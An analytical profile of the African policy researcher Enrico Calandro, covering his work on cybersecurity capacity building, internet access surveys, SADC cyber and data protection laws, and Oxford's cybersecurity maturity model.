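# Enrico Calandro on cybersecurity and AI governance in Africa

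## Calandro's career and the institutions he worked in

Enrico Calandro is a policy researcher who studies internet access and cybersecurity in Africa and the rules that apply to both. He was educated in Italy and South Africa. He worked at Research ICT Africa (RIA), a Cape Town think tank that researches digital policy and surveys internet use across the continent, and from 2020 he co-directed the Cybersecurity Capacity Centre for Southern Africa (C3SA) at the University of Cape Town. He has also chaired the research committee of the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), an international platform for coordinating cybersecurity aid. His main argument is that rules and aid programmes designed elsewhere fail in African states when they ignore unequal access, weak institutions and local politics. He developed this argument, mostly with co-authors, in work on the internet and cybersecurity,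 so separate evidence is needed to determine whether it also applies to artificial intelligence.

Calandro summarised the argument in April 2020 in *RIA joins UCT and University of Oxford* (2020), the press release from Research ICT Africa (RIA) for C3SA's launch. He described countries with low connectivity, weak institutions and little money, where security lags behind digitalisation, and said people there face "a high risk of further marginalisation". On this view, getting more people online may do them less good than expected. Someone whose first bank account is on a phone, in a country with nobody to call after a fraud, has gained a service but also a new way to lose money. The press release was a statement of purpose for a new centre, so evidence for the argument has to come from RIA's After Access household surveys and from later interviews and country assessments.

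### Early posts and the doctorate

Calandro earned a master's degree in communication sciences at the University of Perugia and then did a traineeship in the European Commission's department for information society and media. CIPESA's *Enrico Colandro*, a short biography from 2016 that misspells his surname, also lists private-sector experience as a business developer. Before joining RIA, he worked in Namibia as a technical adviser to the SADC Parliamentary Forum under a UN technical cooperation scheme. His biographies don't give dates for these early posts.

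The Southern African Development Community (SADC) is a regional organisation of 16 states, from Angola and the Democratic Republic of Congo to Mauritius and Seychelles. Its members can agree on common policies and model laws, but each government then has to put them into effect at home. The SADC Parliamentary Forum brings together members of the national parliaments. Calandro advised its information and communication technology (ICT) programme, which put him close to a problem that runs through his later work. Regional agreements are easier to reach than to carry out, and the states that sign them differ enormously in their ability to implement them.

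His 2015 doctoral thesis, at the University of Cape Town's Graduate School of Business, dealt with the governance of telecommunications networks in SADC. According to GFCE's *Enrico Calandro*, the fullest of his biographies, the degree was part of a programme on managing infrastructure reform and regulation. So he came to cybersecurity from the study of regulators and markets, which shows in his usual questions about who coordinates, who pays and who has the authority to act.

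### Research ICT Africa

Calandro was a senior researcher at RIA in 2016 and later its research manager. According to IGF's *Enrico Calandro*, he also led the Regional Academic Network on IT Policies, a group of academics interested in cloud computing, from January 2017. By 2020 he was a senior research associate. He is co-director of C3SA, not of RIA, which is one of C3SA's founding partners.

RIA widened its interests in the same years. In 2018 it set up an Africa Digital Policy Project covering cybersecurity, data protection and privacy, the digital economy, and innovation. Alison Gillwald, a former South African telecommunications regulator, directed RIA for most of Calandro's time there. Canada's International Development Research Centre, a public body that funds research in poorer countries, has long supported RIA. Like most African policy institutes, it therefore depends on outside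 money, although a research funder has less at stake in the findings than a foreign ministry that runs its own cybersecurity programmes.

Calandro also received international grants of his own, including an Open Technology Fund fellowship on information controls, a fellowship from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, and the Amy Mahan scholarship for the advancement of ICT policy in Africa. He later advised a UN Development Programme centre on cross-border data flows.

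### C3SA

C3SA began work in March 2020, at the worst possible moment. It cancelled its launch event, planned for 30 March, because of the pandemic, and started instead with online training from Oxford. Its first country assessment, in Uganda, was to be entirely remote. (Uganda is not a SADC member; the centre's remit was southern Africa "and beyond".)

Cybil Portal's *Cybersecurity Capacity Centre for Southern Africa (C3SA)* lists the centre's four consortium partners: RIA, the University of Cape Town's Department of Information Systems, Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre and the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs. Calandro co-directed the centre with Wallace Chigona, a professor at Cape Town. C3SA's *Dr Enrico Calandro* lists him as co-director of the centre and senior research associate at RIA.

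C3SA works in cyber capacity building, which is outside help, such as training, model laws or technical support, meant to improve a country's ability to secure its networks. The centre was to do research, train people and assess countries with the Capacity Maturity Model (CMM), Oxford's method for grading a country's cybersecurity in five dimensions. Research ICT Africa's *Cybersecurity Capacity Centre for Southern Africa (C3SA)* describes the planned work, including CMM reviews of six countries and separate assessments of how well target countries protect their critical infrastructure. The partners also wanted the centre to be a single entry point for the region, so that organisations would stop duplicating each other's work.

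The Norwegian foreign ministry and the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office funded the centre's start-up project, which ran from January 2020 to December 2021. The centre continued after the project ended. Norway and Britain also supplied two of the four partners, and the assessment method was British. Chigona said at the launch that the country assessments would show what national capacity consists of "from an African perspective", which would be hard to do with a grading scheme that Oxford had already used in more than 80 countries.

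This funding probably shouldn't much reduce a reader's trust in Calandro's criticism of donors, since that criticism runs against the funders' interests. It is more likely to bias which questions get asked. A centre that depends on capacity-building money has good reason to conclude that such aid needs better design, more local research and more coordination, but less reason to ask whether the money would do more good spent on something else.

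### The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise

The GFCE is the main forum where donors, providers and recipients of this kind of aid meet. According to its *Strategic Guidance 2025* (2025), it has mapped and coordinated such projects since 2015. By late 2023 it had more than 200 members, including governments, companies and civil society groups. It runs the Cybil Portal, a free public database of projects, and a "clearing house" in which a government states a need and the GFCE looks for an organisation to meet it and, if possible, a donor to fund the work. Governments strongly influence its direction. The GFCE has appointed officials from India's technology ministry, the US State Department and the Dutch foreign ministry to its steering committee, for example.

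Calandro joined the GFCE's advisory board in June 2018 and became chair of its research committee in June 2020. The committee had ten members from government, universities, think tanks and civil society when GFCE (2020) announced its first meeting that August. Much of its job was to help turn the practical problems of the GFCE's working groups into research questions.

He still held the chair on 28 November 2023, when he moderated a research workshop in Accra the day before a global conference on cyber capacity building. GFCE's *GC3B Research Workshop, 28th November 2023* (2023) lists eight papers, including one by Laban Bagui, Nthabiseng Pule and Shallen Lusinga on the difficulties of cybersecurity strategy in SADC. The chair is his last dated post. Under the rules in GFCE (2020), members serve two years and can renew once, so a second term would have ended around mid-2024. What he has done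 since is unclear.

### Cyber4Dev: an aid programme at work

In 2023 Calandro was also helping to deliver Cyber Resilience for Development (Cyber4Dev), a fairly typical donor-funded programme and a good example of "capacity building" in practice.

*The future of cyber capacity building*, a paper from the EU's security think tank, EUISS, sorts participants in this kind of aid by whether they finance, receive or implement it. The European Union financed Cyber4Dev, and NI-CO (Northern Ireland Cooperation Overseas) implemented it with the British and Dutch foreign ministries and Estonia's Information System Authority, another body abbreviated as RIA. The programme ran from December 2017 to January 2024. Its page on the EU website Capacity4dev, *Cyber Resilience for Development (Cyber4Dev)* (2023), gives the budget as "€11.05", presumably in millions. The nine priority countries included Botswana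 and Mauritius, both SADC members, and the programme did some work in many other countries.

In Botswana, as Cybil Portal records, the programme worked at several levels:

- With the Ministry of Transport and Communications, it helped to carry out the national cybersecurity strategy, the government's plan for protecting its infrastructure and services, and advised on the laws to go with it.
- With the communications regulator, it supported an incident response team (CSIRT), which prevents, analyses and responds to attacks. Advisers scored the team's maturity on a standard scale and used the results to back its application to FIRST, the international association of such teams.
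- They also visited organisations that the team serves, including the civil aviation authority and the defence force, to see how well protected they were.
- With a local NGO, it set up six youth chapters and trained 155 people, 68% of them female, to pass on basic security advice to their peers.

C3SA appears in the Botswana work as well. The two organisations cooperated on a workshop to prepare delegates for an international cyber strategy competition.

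The programme also promoted multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, technical bodies, academics and civil society make the rules together, rather than governments settling matters among themselves. In Botswana, it supported a committee for a national centre of excellence, with members from public bodies, private firms and universities. Apart from fairness, a practical reason for this approach is that the people who run a country's networks often do not work for the state. Anatolie Golovco, who coordinates cybersecurity in the office of Moldova's prime minister, gave an example in October 2023. Private contractors handle much of the computing for Moldova's local authorities, but the European Commission said it could invite only public servants to its training. The Moldovans had to look for a legal way to include the contractors.

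Golovco was speaking at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting on internet policy that is itself multistakeholder. Calandro moderated the session, which was about why cybersecurity aid is so badly coordinated. IGF (2023) lists him as a member of the technical community from the Western European group of countries, affiliated with Cyber4Dev. Rita Maduo Badumeleng, of Botswana's national CSIRT, was the only one of the seven panellists from Africa.

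Badumeleng told the session that Africa lacks training tailored to the different parts of cybersecurity work, and that poor coordination leaves gaps for attackers to use. Tereza Horejsova of the GFCE blamed the poor coordination on donors, implementers and recipients, who share little information because they suspect they will lose projects or control if they do. As a result, a small government may have to go through a separate needs assessment for every project it is offered. Calandro agreed from experience, explaining that implementers compete because funds are limited and the projects are expensive to deliver properly (transcript in IGF, 2023).

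The other complaint was about time. Golovco argued that donors work to a project calendar while people learn at their own speed, so funding tends to shift towards equipment, which is easier to buy on schedule. Germany's cyber ambassador, Regine Grienberger, admitted that her foreign office plans this spending one year at a time. Calandro thought projects should be built around how fast people can learn, though he doubted donors could always allow it.

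Coordination sometimes works. Hiroto Yamazaki of Japan's development agency described a new project in Cambodia that was due to assess the national CSIRT. The agency then discovered that Cyber4Dev had made the same assessment a few years before, and used those results instead. This is encouraging, though the discovery seems to have depended a good deal on luck.

None of this shows whether the aid makes anyone safer. Cyber4Dev counted more than 7,500 people trained in over 235 activities, and contact with over 380 public institutions, but these figures measure effort. A country could send hundreds of officials on courses and still be unable to handle a serious attack, especially if the best of them then leave for better-paid jobs. Calandro conceded much of this at the IGF. He said that EU-funded projects have to demonstrate their impact individually, and that he did not think anyone measured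 their combined effect.

His other 2023 appearance for the programme is in tension with his main argument. In *Building Cyber Resilience for Development*, presented at a conference held by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, Calandro (2023) recommended including the European Cybersecurity Skills Framework, ENISA's catalogue of job roles and the skills they need, in aid projects outside the EU. One benefit he listed was support for the EU's ambition to become a global reference body on cyber skills and standards. But a catalogue drawn up for European employers is the kind of externally designed tool he warns about. His recommendation can reasonably be defended, because a shared vocabulary for skills imposes much less than a model law does, and he also wanted projects to put people ahead of technology. Still, the slides contain nothing on how Botswana or Mauritius might adapt the framework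 to their own conditions, and he was presenting an EU-funded project to an EU agency.

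## Surveys of who gets online and on what terms

Calandro's warning that new internet users may end up worse off depends on who those users are, and mobile operators' records show little about that. Gillwald explained the problem in a 2018 column for TechCentral. People in the seven African countries surveyed had two SIM cards each on average, probably to get a signal where their main network had none or to make cheaper calls, and the operators' figures counted each of them as two subscribers. Most customers also pay in advance, and figures on prepaid accounts do not show users' gender, age or income. The records also do not show why other people are not customers. Research ICT Africa has run its own surveys since 2004 to fill these gaps.

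### How the surveys work

A nationally representative survey selects people at random so that the results can represent the whole population, including those who are offline. RIA starts from the national census, which divides a country into small enumeration areas. It randomly selects urban and rural areas separately, giving larger areas a higher chance of selection. Fieldworkers list the households in each selected area and pick 24 at random. In each household, they randomly choose one person aged 15 or over, so that they don't just interview whoever answers the door.

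In the 2011–12 round, RIA deliberately oversampled townspeople (60% of the sample), then corrected for this by weighting each answer by the inverse of the person's chance of selection. Someone picked from a household of four adults therefore counts four times as much as a neighbour who lives alone.

RIA wanted to estimate a share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. A simple random sample would need 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 384 people, where 0.5 assumes the worst case of an evenly split population. But neighbours tend to resemble each other, so 24 interviews in one place yield less information than 24 scattered across the country. RIA therefore doubled the minimum to 768 people per country, which is enough for a national average but rather few for estimates about smaller groups or areas.

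### The eleven-country study

Stork, Calandro and Gillwald (2013), in *Understanding internet going mobile*, reported the results of the 2011–12 round for eleven countries. An article from the World Economic Forum (2015) was still calling it the most reliable survey of how far internet use had spread. In ten of the countries (all but Nigeria), 15.5% of people aged 15 or over used the internet on average, with large differences between them:

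| Country | Online, 2007–08 | Online, 2011–12 | Users who first went online by phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 15.0% | 33.7% | 34.9% |
| Botswana | 5.8% | 29.0% | 29.4% |
| Kenya | 15.0% | 26.3% | 31.1% |
| Nigeria | no figure | 18.4% | 54.8% |
| Namibia | 8.8% | 16.2% | 49.9% |
| Cameroon | 13.0% | 14.1% | 17.9% |
| Ghana | 5.6% | 12.7% | 29.5% |
| Uganda | 2.4% | 7.9% | 71.8% |
| Rwanda | 2.0% | 6.0% | 29.2% |
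| Tanzania | 2.2% | 3.5% | 54.2% |
| Ethiopia | 0.7% | 2.7% | 66.7% |

The title refers to the last column. Earlier users had first gone online on computers at work, at school or in internet cafés, while a second wave was starting on phones. A phone costs less than a computer, takes less skill and works without electricity at home. Fewer than 20% of households in Tanzania, Uganda, Rwanda and Ethiopia had electricity from the grid. But in Tanzania, 19% of phone owners had a handset that could browse the internet, and only 5% browsed on it.

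RIA also asked people why they were offline. Outside Ethiopia, at least three-quarters of non-users said they did not know how to use the internet, and more than half said it was too expensive. In Ethiopia only 5% mentioned the price. Stork and his co-authors connected this with how the state set the price, though they added that it was still high. A simpler explanation is that 87% of Ethiopian non-users said they did not know what the internet was, so they would hardly have known what it cost.

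On gender, the authors relied on earlier modelling by Milek, Stork and Gillwald. Women were less likely than men to own a phone, but this difference disappeared among women and men with similar income, education and employment. The authors inferred that schooling and jobs for women would do more to close the gap than special handsets or cheaper tariffs. This is plausible, although the modelling covered phone ownership and not internet use.

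Their other recommendations were to encourage competition between mobile networks, cut taxes on devices and teach people to use them. They also wanted far more attention to trust, privacy and security, which became Calandro's main subject.

Cameroon's and Tanzania's increases, each of little more than a percentage point, are probably too small to distinguish from chance. The finding that almost half of Ethiopia's users had started within the past year may depend on a few dozen interviews. Users were 2.7% of the 768 Ethiopians, or about 21 people, though the extra urban interviews would have raised that number somewhat.

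The explanations are also less certain than the numbers. Stork and his co-authors thought Ethiopia's low figure probably resulted from its telecoms monopoly. They may well have been right, but Tanzania had no such monopoly and was barely ahead, and both countries were short of electricity. A survey can show that few people are online under a policy, but to show that the policy is responsible, researchers would need to compare the result with what would have happened without it.

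### What Calandro contributed

Stork led the household surveys, and he and Mariama Deen-Swarray prepared and analysed the data. Calandro and Mpho Moyo coordinated the other half of the research across the countries, which covered assessments of regulators, supply-side indicators and prices. This division of labour fits Calandro's training in telecoms regulation. He also reviewed colleagues' work and was second author of the comparative paper. In a related paper, *Predictors of mobile internet usage in 10 African countries*, Calandro, as first author, and Wang treated phones and the internet as ways to widen what people are able to do with their lives.

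He deserves much less credit for After Access, the name under which RIA continued the surveys. The main report on the 2017–18 round is *A demand-side view of mobile internet from 10 African countries* (Gillwald and Mothobi, 2019). Calandro is not among the country partners and consultants RIA names for the 2022 round. His known contribution to After Access is a paper with Valentina Baú that used the 2017 data to study online freedom.

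### After Access

In 2017–18, South Africa was the only one of the ten African countries with more than half its population online. The 2022 round, which ran into 2023 with a grant from the Gates Foundation, covered Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda. In each country, RIA interviewed at least 1,000 households and one randomly chosen person per household, and surveyed very small businesses in the same areas.

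RIA presented the results in November 2024 at the African School on Internet Governance (AfriSIG), a training programme, in slides published as AfriSIG's *After Access 2022-2023* (2024). Internet access had reached 38% overall, but most adults in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Uganda were still offline. Almost everyone who was online used a smartphone. Many people could not afford one, and the cost of data was the main limit on use among those already connected. Nearly half of respondents (48%) either were unaware of the internet or lacked the skills to use it.

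Cheap data does not solve this by itself. By late 2024, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Uganda were among the ten African countries with the lowest dollar prices for a gigabyte a month. But the same price is harder to afford without a job, and RIA blames unemployment and inflation for the weak effect of low prices.

Internet use has grown slowly in Uganda. About 8% of adults were online in both 2011–12 and 2018, and 22% were in 2022, according to Research ICT Africa's *Digital Africa post the pandemic*. In that year, 68% owned a mobile phone of any kind, but only 16% had a smartphone and 2% a computer.

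RIA's slides give the gap between men's and women's internet access as a percentage. Some of the figures exceed 100%, so they must measure how much higher men's access is, relative to women's. A gap of 50% therefore means men are one and a half times as likely as women to be online.

| Country | 2012 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 36% | 16% | 2% |
| Kenya | 60% | 36% | 23% |
| Ghana | 91% | 41% | 27% |
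| Ethiopia | 106% | not surveyed | 52% |
| Nigeria | 48% | 59% | 54% |
| Uganda | 116% | 29% | 57% |

The gap fell steadily in the first three countries, and South Africa has nearly closed it, but Nigeria made no progress. These figures don't capture what happens within households, so RIA also ran a separate gender study, with more than 1,000 in-depth interviews in Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Uganda. ITU's *Beyond the Access Gap*, a conference page from the UN's telecommunications agency, describes husbands who control access to the phone and women who ration their data. This suggests that the 2013 emphasis on income and education was incomplete, because a woman could have both and still have to ask to use the phone.

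### The digital inequality paradox

Digital inequality, meaning differences in who can get online, afford it and benefit from it, can persist after the networks arrive. RIA argues that it may even grow. In its "digital inequality paradox", each more advanced technology amplifies existing inequalities, which themselves reflect older ones in income and education. With basic phones, the important difference is between people who have one and people who don't. The internet adds a further difference between those with the money and skills to work, trade or study online and those who are, in RIA's words, "barely online".

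Among internet users in the 2022 survey round, 97% of both men and women used social networks, but only 19% of men and 15% of women did any online work, and 29% of men and 22% of women used government services. Small businesses show a similar pattern. In Ghana, 47% had a smartphone and 22% used the internet for business. Research ICT Africa's *After Access 2022-2023* (2026), a report on platform work such as ride-hailing and data entry, likewise found that the new jobs were layered onto existing inequalities, including some people and excluding others.

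Independent evidence comes from Afrobarometer, a network that surveys public opinion across Africa. Its surveys in 39 countries between late 2021 and mid-2023 found that 47% of people owned a smartphone but only 31% used the internet daily. Afrobarometer judged that 42% had the devices, electricity and internet access needed to take part effectively in the digital economy. The share ranged from over three-quarters in Mauritius and Seychelles to about one in ten in Malawi and Madagascar, all SADC members.

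Participation is very uneven, but it is harder to say whether technology is widening inequality. For access, the answer depends partly on whether the gap is measured in relative terms or in percentage points. In Uganda, the relative gap between men and women fell from 116% in 2012 to 57% in 2022, but far more people were online by then. If men and women are equally numerous, the figures imply that about 11% of men and 5% of women were online in 2012, compared with 27% and 17% in 2022, so the gap grew from roughly six percentage points to ten.

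South Africa is harder to explain with the paradox, because its gender gap in access has almost vanished on either measure. RIA can reply that the important inequality has moved from access to use, and men there still use the internet for more purposes. But to show that the internet amplifies inequality, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and compare how their incomes changed, and RIA draws a new random sample in each round. The paradox describes well who benefits, but its explanation of why they benefit is plausible but unproven.

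### From unequal access to insecurity

Calandro adds that security is part of this inequality. People now coming online tend to have less money and education than earlier users. They use cheap phones, may not recognise a scam, and live in countries with few security specialists and weak cybercrime and data protection laws.

He applied this to the pandemic at an online seminar hosted by the ITU on 29 July 2020. The ITU (2020) started from the idea that digital exclusion weakens public health policy, since people with bad connections or few skills struggle to find and understand official advice. Gillwald spoke about the economic side, and pointed out in *New Digital Deal for Post COVID economic recovery* (2020) that people offline during lockdowns could lose access to social grants, unemployment claims and even food relief.

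Calandro (2020), in *(Cyber) Security aspects of digital exclusion*, described the dangers facing people who did get online: false health information, online violence against women and girls, loss of privacy and pandemic-related cybercrime. He then asked whether SADC countries were ready for these dangers, comparing all 16 by their policies, laws and incident response teams. The talk mainly set out an agenda. It discussed exclusion and security together but did not measure whether excluded groups suffered more attacks.

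Later evidence supports part of his argument. Afrobarometer's *Africans are increasingly online, but awareness and practice of digital safety remain low* (2026) reports a telephone survey of internet users in seven countries. According to APAnews' *Africans are increasingly connected but digital security remains weak*, 52% worried about the security of their personal data, but only 32% knew "somewhat" or "a lot" about how to protect it. IT-Online noted that few used stronger protections such as two-factor authentication. These averages don't separate new users from experienced ones, though, and many people who have been online for decades also reuse passwords.

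The case for worrying about poorer users may depend more on what happens after an attack than on the risk of one. A working paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, argues that vulnerable users of digital financial services are the least able to recover from harm and may leave the digital economy altogether. Even if rich and poor users faced the same risk of fraud, a loss that only annoyed a rich user could use up a poor user's food money for a month.

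### Online freedom in three countries

In *The Experience of Internet Freedom Among African Users* (2020), Baú, of the University of New South Wales, and Calandro asked whether users feel free to speak online. They used RIA's 2017 surveys of 1,808 people in Nigeria, 1,211 in Rwanda and 1,815 in South Africa. Existing studies had mostly measured technical blocking or relied on expert opinion.

Most internet users in all three countries (59% in Nigeria and 76% in both Rwanda and South Africa) were unwilling to discuss politics on social media at all. People who did discuss sensitive subjects often preferred closed groups. Baú and Calandro concluded that most users do not trust the public part of social media.

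The paper is less convincing about the reasons for this caution. In the discussion, the authors say that it does not seem to come from privacy or security worries, since few users reported such worries or had experienced cybercrime, and that its causes are beyond the scope of the research. But in the conclusion, they say that bad experiences with fraud and hacking have limited what people say. The first position fits their data better.

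Government repression does not adequately explain this reluctance either. The authors describe severe restrictions on expression in Rwanda and a free and open internet in South Africa, but users in the two countries were equally reluctant to talk about politics. People in all three countries were also very reluctant to discuss their finances, and 68% to 80% refused entirely. Censorship is not needed to explain those refusals, so some of what looks like fear may be ordinary discretion. But Rwandans who fear their government might not admit it to an interviewer, so the survey could equally understate the problem.

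The same data allow a rough check of the link between inequality and cybercrime. Among internet users, 6.1% in Nigeria and 6.8% in South Africa said that someone had conned them online and taken their money. Baú and Calandro suggest that mobile internet has made less educated users more vulnerable, but they do not test this by breaking down the losses by education or income.

Even then, they would have counted only the attacks that people noticed and were willing to report. Someone whose data leaks from a bank or a government database may never learn of it, and household interviews cannot show whether the bank had defences or the government had anyone to investigate.

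## Interviews, policy mapping and maturity assessments in southern Africa

Calandro read governments' laws and policies and interviewed people in the field to find out what cyber defences existed. He later co-directed a centre that assessed countries' cybersecurity maturity. He wanted to know why some states were much better prepared than others, even though they had signed the same regional agreements and often dealt with the same donors.

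### South Africa's policy on paper

South Africa had more cybersecurity policy than most of its neighbours, but Calandro still thought it was badly prepared. In September 2018 the country's communications regulator, ICASA, opened an inquiry into whether it should have a role in cybersecurity, for example by regulating standards or supporting research and training. ICASA received 13 written submissions, according to its *Findings Document and Position Paper*. Calandro wrote one of them, Research ICT Africa's *Submission to the Inquiry into the role and responsibilities* (2018), with contributions from Anri van der Spuy and Ian Brown.

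South Africa's cabinet adopted a National Cybersecurity Policy Framework in 2012, but the government did not release it until the end of 2015. The framework gave the State Security Agency overall responsibility, and the agency's director-general chaired the committee in charge of strategy. The telecommunications department was to run a hub where companies and civil society could work with the government on incidents. The science department was to develop skills, but had largely failed to do so by 2018. Calandro expected rivalry between ministers to make coordination difficult. He also doubted that the government had the administrative and technical skills to run the system it had designed, and thought its emphasis on state security would prove costly and unsustainable.

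Nobody had good figures on the attacks themselves. The submission cites Van Niekerk's count of 54 known incidents between 1994 and 2016, little more than two a year, which must be a small fraction of the total. In one of them, in 2009, criminals used duplicate SIM cards to intercept the one-time codes banks send to customers, and reportedly stole about 7 million rand.

Calandro recommended that ICASA arrange an independent assessment of the country's cybersecurity, help draft a national strategy based on the results, and then support training for officials and public awareness campaigns. He suggested that ICASA ask internet providers to report threats to the existing response teams rather than measure threats itself, which it lacked the skills to do. His models were Mauritius, whose regulator works on the national strategy alongside banks and energy companies, and Ghana, whose regulator has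 its own response team and has trained judges and prosecutors with the Council of Europe.

Other respondents to the inquiry were more cautious. Engineering News' *Icasa urged to tread cautiously regarding cybersecurity role* reports warnings that the regulator should not take on more work while it lacked the money and staff for its existing duties, especially after a budget cut. This is a good objection, and close to Calandro's own complaint about the policy framework. Arranging an assessment might be cheap, particularly if a donor paid, but supporting a national training programme would not be.

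### The 2019 study

In *Unpacking Cyber-Capacity Building in Shaping Cyberspace Governance* (2019), Calandro and Nils Berglund asked why capacity building had not harmonised cyber policy across SADC. Harmonised laws matter because cybercrime easily crosses borders. If a fraudster in one country robs a bank customer in another, the police may get no help from abroad unless both countries treat the act as a crime and have agreed how to share evidence.

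For the study, Calandro and Berglund mapped the policies of all 16 member states and interviewed five of the 19 people they invited. The mapping showed that by the end of 2019, only Botswana, Mauritius and South Africa had a national cybersecurity policy or strategy.

They gave several explanations for this:

- **Uneven development.** SADC includes both Mauritius and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and the same model law is of little use to a state that has no investigators to enforce it.
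- **Competing donor agendas.** Donors bring their own priorities and methods, so a government that accepts help from several of them may end up with projects that don't fit together.
- **Company priorities.** Technology companies also offer advice and training, but they have products to sell.
- **Weak institutions.** A ministry may adopt a policy without having the staff, money or authority to carry it out.
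- **Restrictions on rights.** Some governments use cybercrime laws against their critics, so help with drafting such laws can strengthen the state without making users safer.

Weak institutions and repression need different remedies. If a government cannot carry out a good law, training and money should help. If it wants the law to silence journalists, training its police may make matters worse, and a donor would do better to insist on safeguards or stay away.

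The EUISS paper on capacity building makes a related distinction between operational and ideological fragmentation. Operational fragmentation, such as two donors paying for the same assessment, should be fairly easy to reduce with a shared database. Better coordination won't do much about ideological fragmentation, where governments disagree on what cybersecurity is for.

The study's five interviews can reveal how a problem arises, but they are too few to show how common it is or to rule out other problems. If one in five experts in the region knew of another obstacle, there would be about a one in three chance (0.8⁵) that none of five experts chosen at random knew of it. The sample also wasn't random, since these were the five people out of 19 whom the researchers managed to interview, and officials with the most to say about a repressive law may be the least free to talk. At least 11 of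 the 16 states had no interviewee of their own, unless some people spoke for several countries.

The mapping covers every state, but it only counts documents. It lists South Africa as one of three successes because of a framework that Calandro had criticised at length a year earlier. The title of Malawi's national strategy covers 2019 to 2024, so whether the strategy belongs in the 2019 count depends on when a document becomes official.

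The pattern fits the uneven development explanation, since the three countries are among the richest in the region. The fit isn't perfect, because Seychelles is richer per person than any of them and was not on the list. The evidence on donors is weaker. Competing donors worked across the whole region, and Calandro and Berglund had no comparison group where donors cooperated, so they could not show that competition caused the failure.

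Calandro also had a stake in the study's recommendation of more coordination through bodies such as the GFCE, where he already held a post, and C3SA, where he soon would. That doesn't make the advice wrong, since people who think coordination is important tend to join coordinating bodies, but the case for it should rest on more than five interviews.

### Model laws and the Zambian example

SADC's main tool for harmonisation was a set of model laws on cybercrime, data protection and electronic transactions, which its ministers adopted in 2012 as drafts for each state to adapt and pass. The ITU had helped to prepare them with European Union money, so they were partly designed from outside the region, an approach Calandro distrusts.

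By 2021, according to SADC's *41st Summit Brochure*, all member states had either transposed the model laws on e-commerce and cybercrime or had "an existing legal framework in place". A state would meet the second condition even if its old law differed from the model in every important respect, so this shows that every state had some law but gives little evidence about whether the laws were compatible. SADC was still looking for a country to host a regional incident response team.

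Zambia shows how a country can adopt all the right laws and policies without settling the worry about rights. It passed a Computer Misuse and Crimes Act in 2004 and had a national response team from 2012, which the ITU helped to set up, but at the end of 2019 it had no national cybersecurity policy. In March 2021 it enacted laws on cybersecurity and cybercrime, data protection, and electronic transactions, and it adopted a national cybersecurity policy the same year. On a map like Calandro and Berglund's, these changes would have moved Zambia from the back of the region to near the front.

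Civil society groups challenged the cybercrime law in court because they feared the government would use it against critics before the August election. On election day, Zambians lost access to WhatsApp and other social media, and the High Court ordered the authorities to restore it. The country's better score did not prevent the block, whether or not the new Act contributed to it.

The opposition won the election, and its leader, Hakainde Hichilema, became president. In April 2025 he signed a Cyber Security Act and a Cyber Crimes Act to replace the 2021 Act. The US embassy warned Americans in Zambia that the authorities could now intercept a very wide range of calls and messages. The government replied that officials would still need a court's permission. Two rival parties have both chosen laws with broad powers, so blaming the problem on one repressive administration would be too simple.

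### Cybercrime laws and data protection laws

Calandro argued that SADC states had been quicker to pass cybercrime laws than laws protecting users and their data. The dates of their first main statutes provide a rough test:

| Country | First cybercrime provisions | General data protection law | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia | 2004 | 2021 | 17 |
| Botswana | 2007 | 2018 | 11 |
| South Africa | 2002 | 2013 | 11 |
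| Malawi | 2016 | 2024 | 8 |
| Tanzania | 2015 | 2022 | 7 |
| Mauritius | 2003 | 2004 | 1 |
| Eswatini | 2022 | 2022 | 0 |
| Angola | 2020 | 2011 | −9 |

He was mostly right about the period before 2020. Angola and Lesotho are exceptions. Lesotho passed a data protection law in 2011 and was still debating a cybercrime bill more than a decade later. The gap has closed considerably since 2020. Zambia and Zimbabwe passed data protection laws in 2021, Eswatini and Tanzania in 2022, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Seychelles in 2023, and Malawi in 2024. By the end of 2024, at least 13 of the 16 states had a general data protection law, while Namibia and Mozambique did not.

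Even after a law is passed, enforcement can be delayed. Lesotho went for years without the commission that was supposed to enforce its Act. South Africa passed its Protection of Personal Information Act in 2013, but Research ICT Africa noted five years later that it had only partly come into effect, and companies did not have to comply in full until July 2021.

South African legislators also narrowed the country's cybercrime bill, which supports Calandro's point. It began as the Cybercrimes and Cybersecurity Bill, but in October 2018 the justice department presented a renamed version without the cybersecurity provisions. The criminal offences remained and became law in 2021. It is easier to pass laws that punish attackers than laws that make ministries and companies spend money on protecting their systems.

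The two main treaties have had limited success in the region. The African Union's 2014 Malabo Convention covers electronic transactions, data protection and cybersecurity. It took effect in June 2023, after 15 states ratified it, including five from SADC: Angola, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia and Zambia. Namibia and Mozambique ratified it without a general data protection law at home, so ratification is a poor guide to what protection people have.

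The Budapest Convention is the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime. Its members agree to outlaw a common list of offences and to help each other obtain electronic evidence. Mauritius joined in 2013. South Africa signed in 2001 but had not ratified it by the time of Calandro's submission.

### How the maturity model works

The CMM, from Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), is meant for assessing more than policy documents. Calandro recommended it to South Africa in 2018, before C3SA existed.

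The current edition, GCSCC's *Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations (CMM)* (2021), divides a country's capacity into five dimensions:

1. Policy and strategy, including incident response and the protection of critical infrastructure.
2. Culture and society, such as whether users trust online services and know how to report a crime.
3. Knowledge and capabilities, meaning education, training, awareness and research.
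4. Legal and regulatory frameworks, including whether police and courts can apply them.
5. Standards and technologies, from software quality and the resilience of networks to the responsible disclosure of security flaws.

Each dimension contains several factors, and each factor has narrower aspects that reviewers grade separately on a five-stage scale. At the start-up stage, a country has done nothing or has only begun to discuss the matter. At the formative stage, some work has begun, but it is patchy or badly organised. At the established stage, the main elements exist and function. At the strategic stage, the country has also decided which elements matter most and funded them. At the dynamic stage, it can change course quickly as threats change.

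A review starts with desk research and consultation in the country. The researchers hold group discussions with officials, police, companies, universities and civil society, and ask for evidence on specific indicators. For incident response, they might ask whether a national team exists, has a clear mandate and keeps a record of incidents. A country reaches a stage only if there is evidence for every indicator at that stage. The researchers then write a report with the grades and recommended actions.

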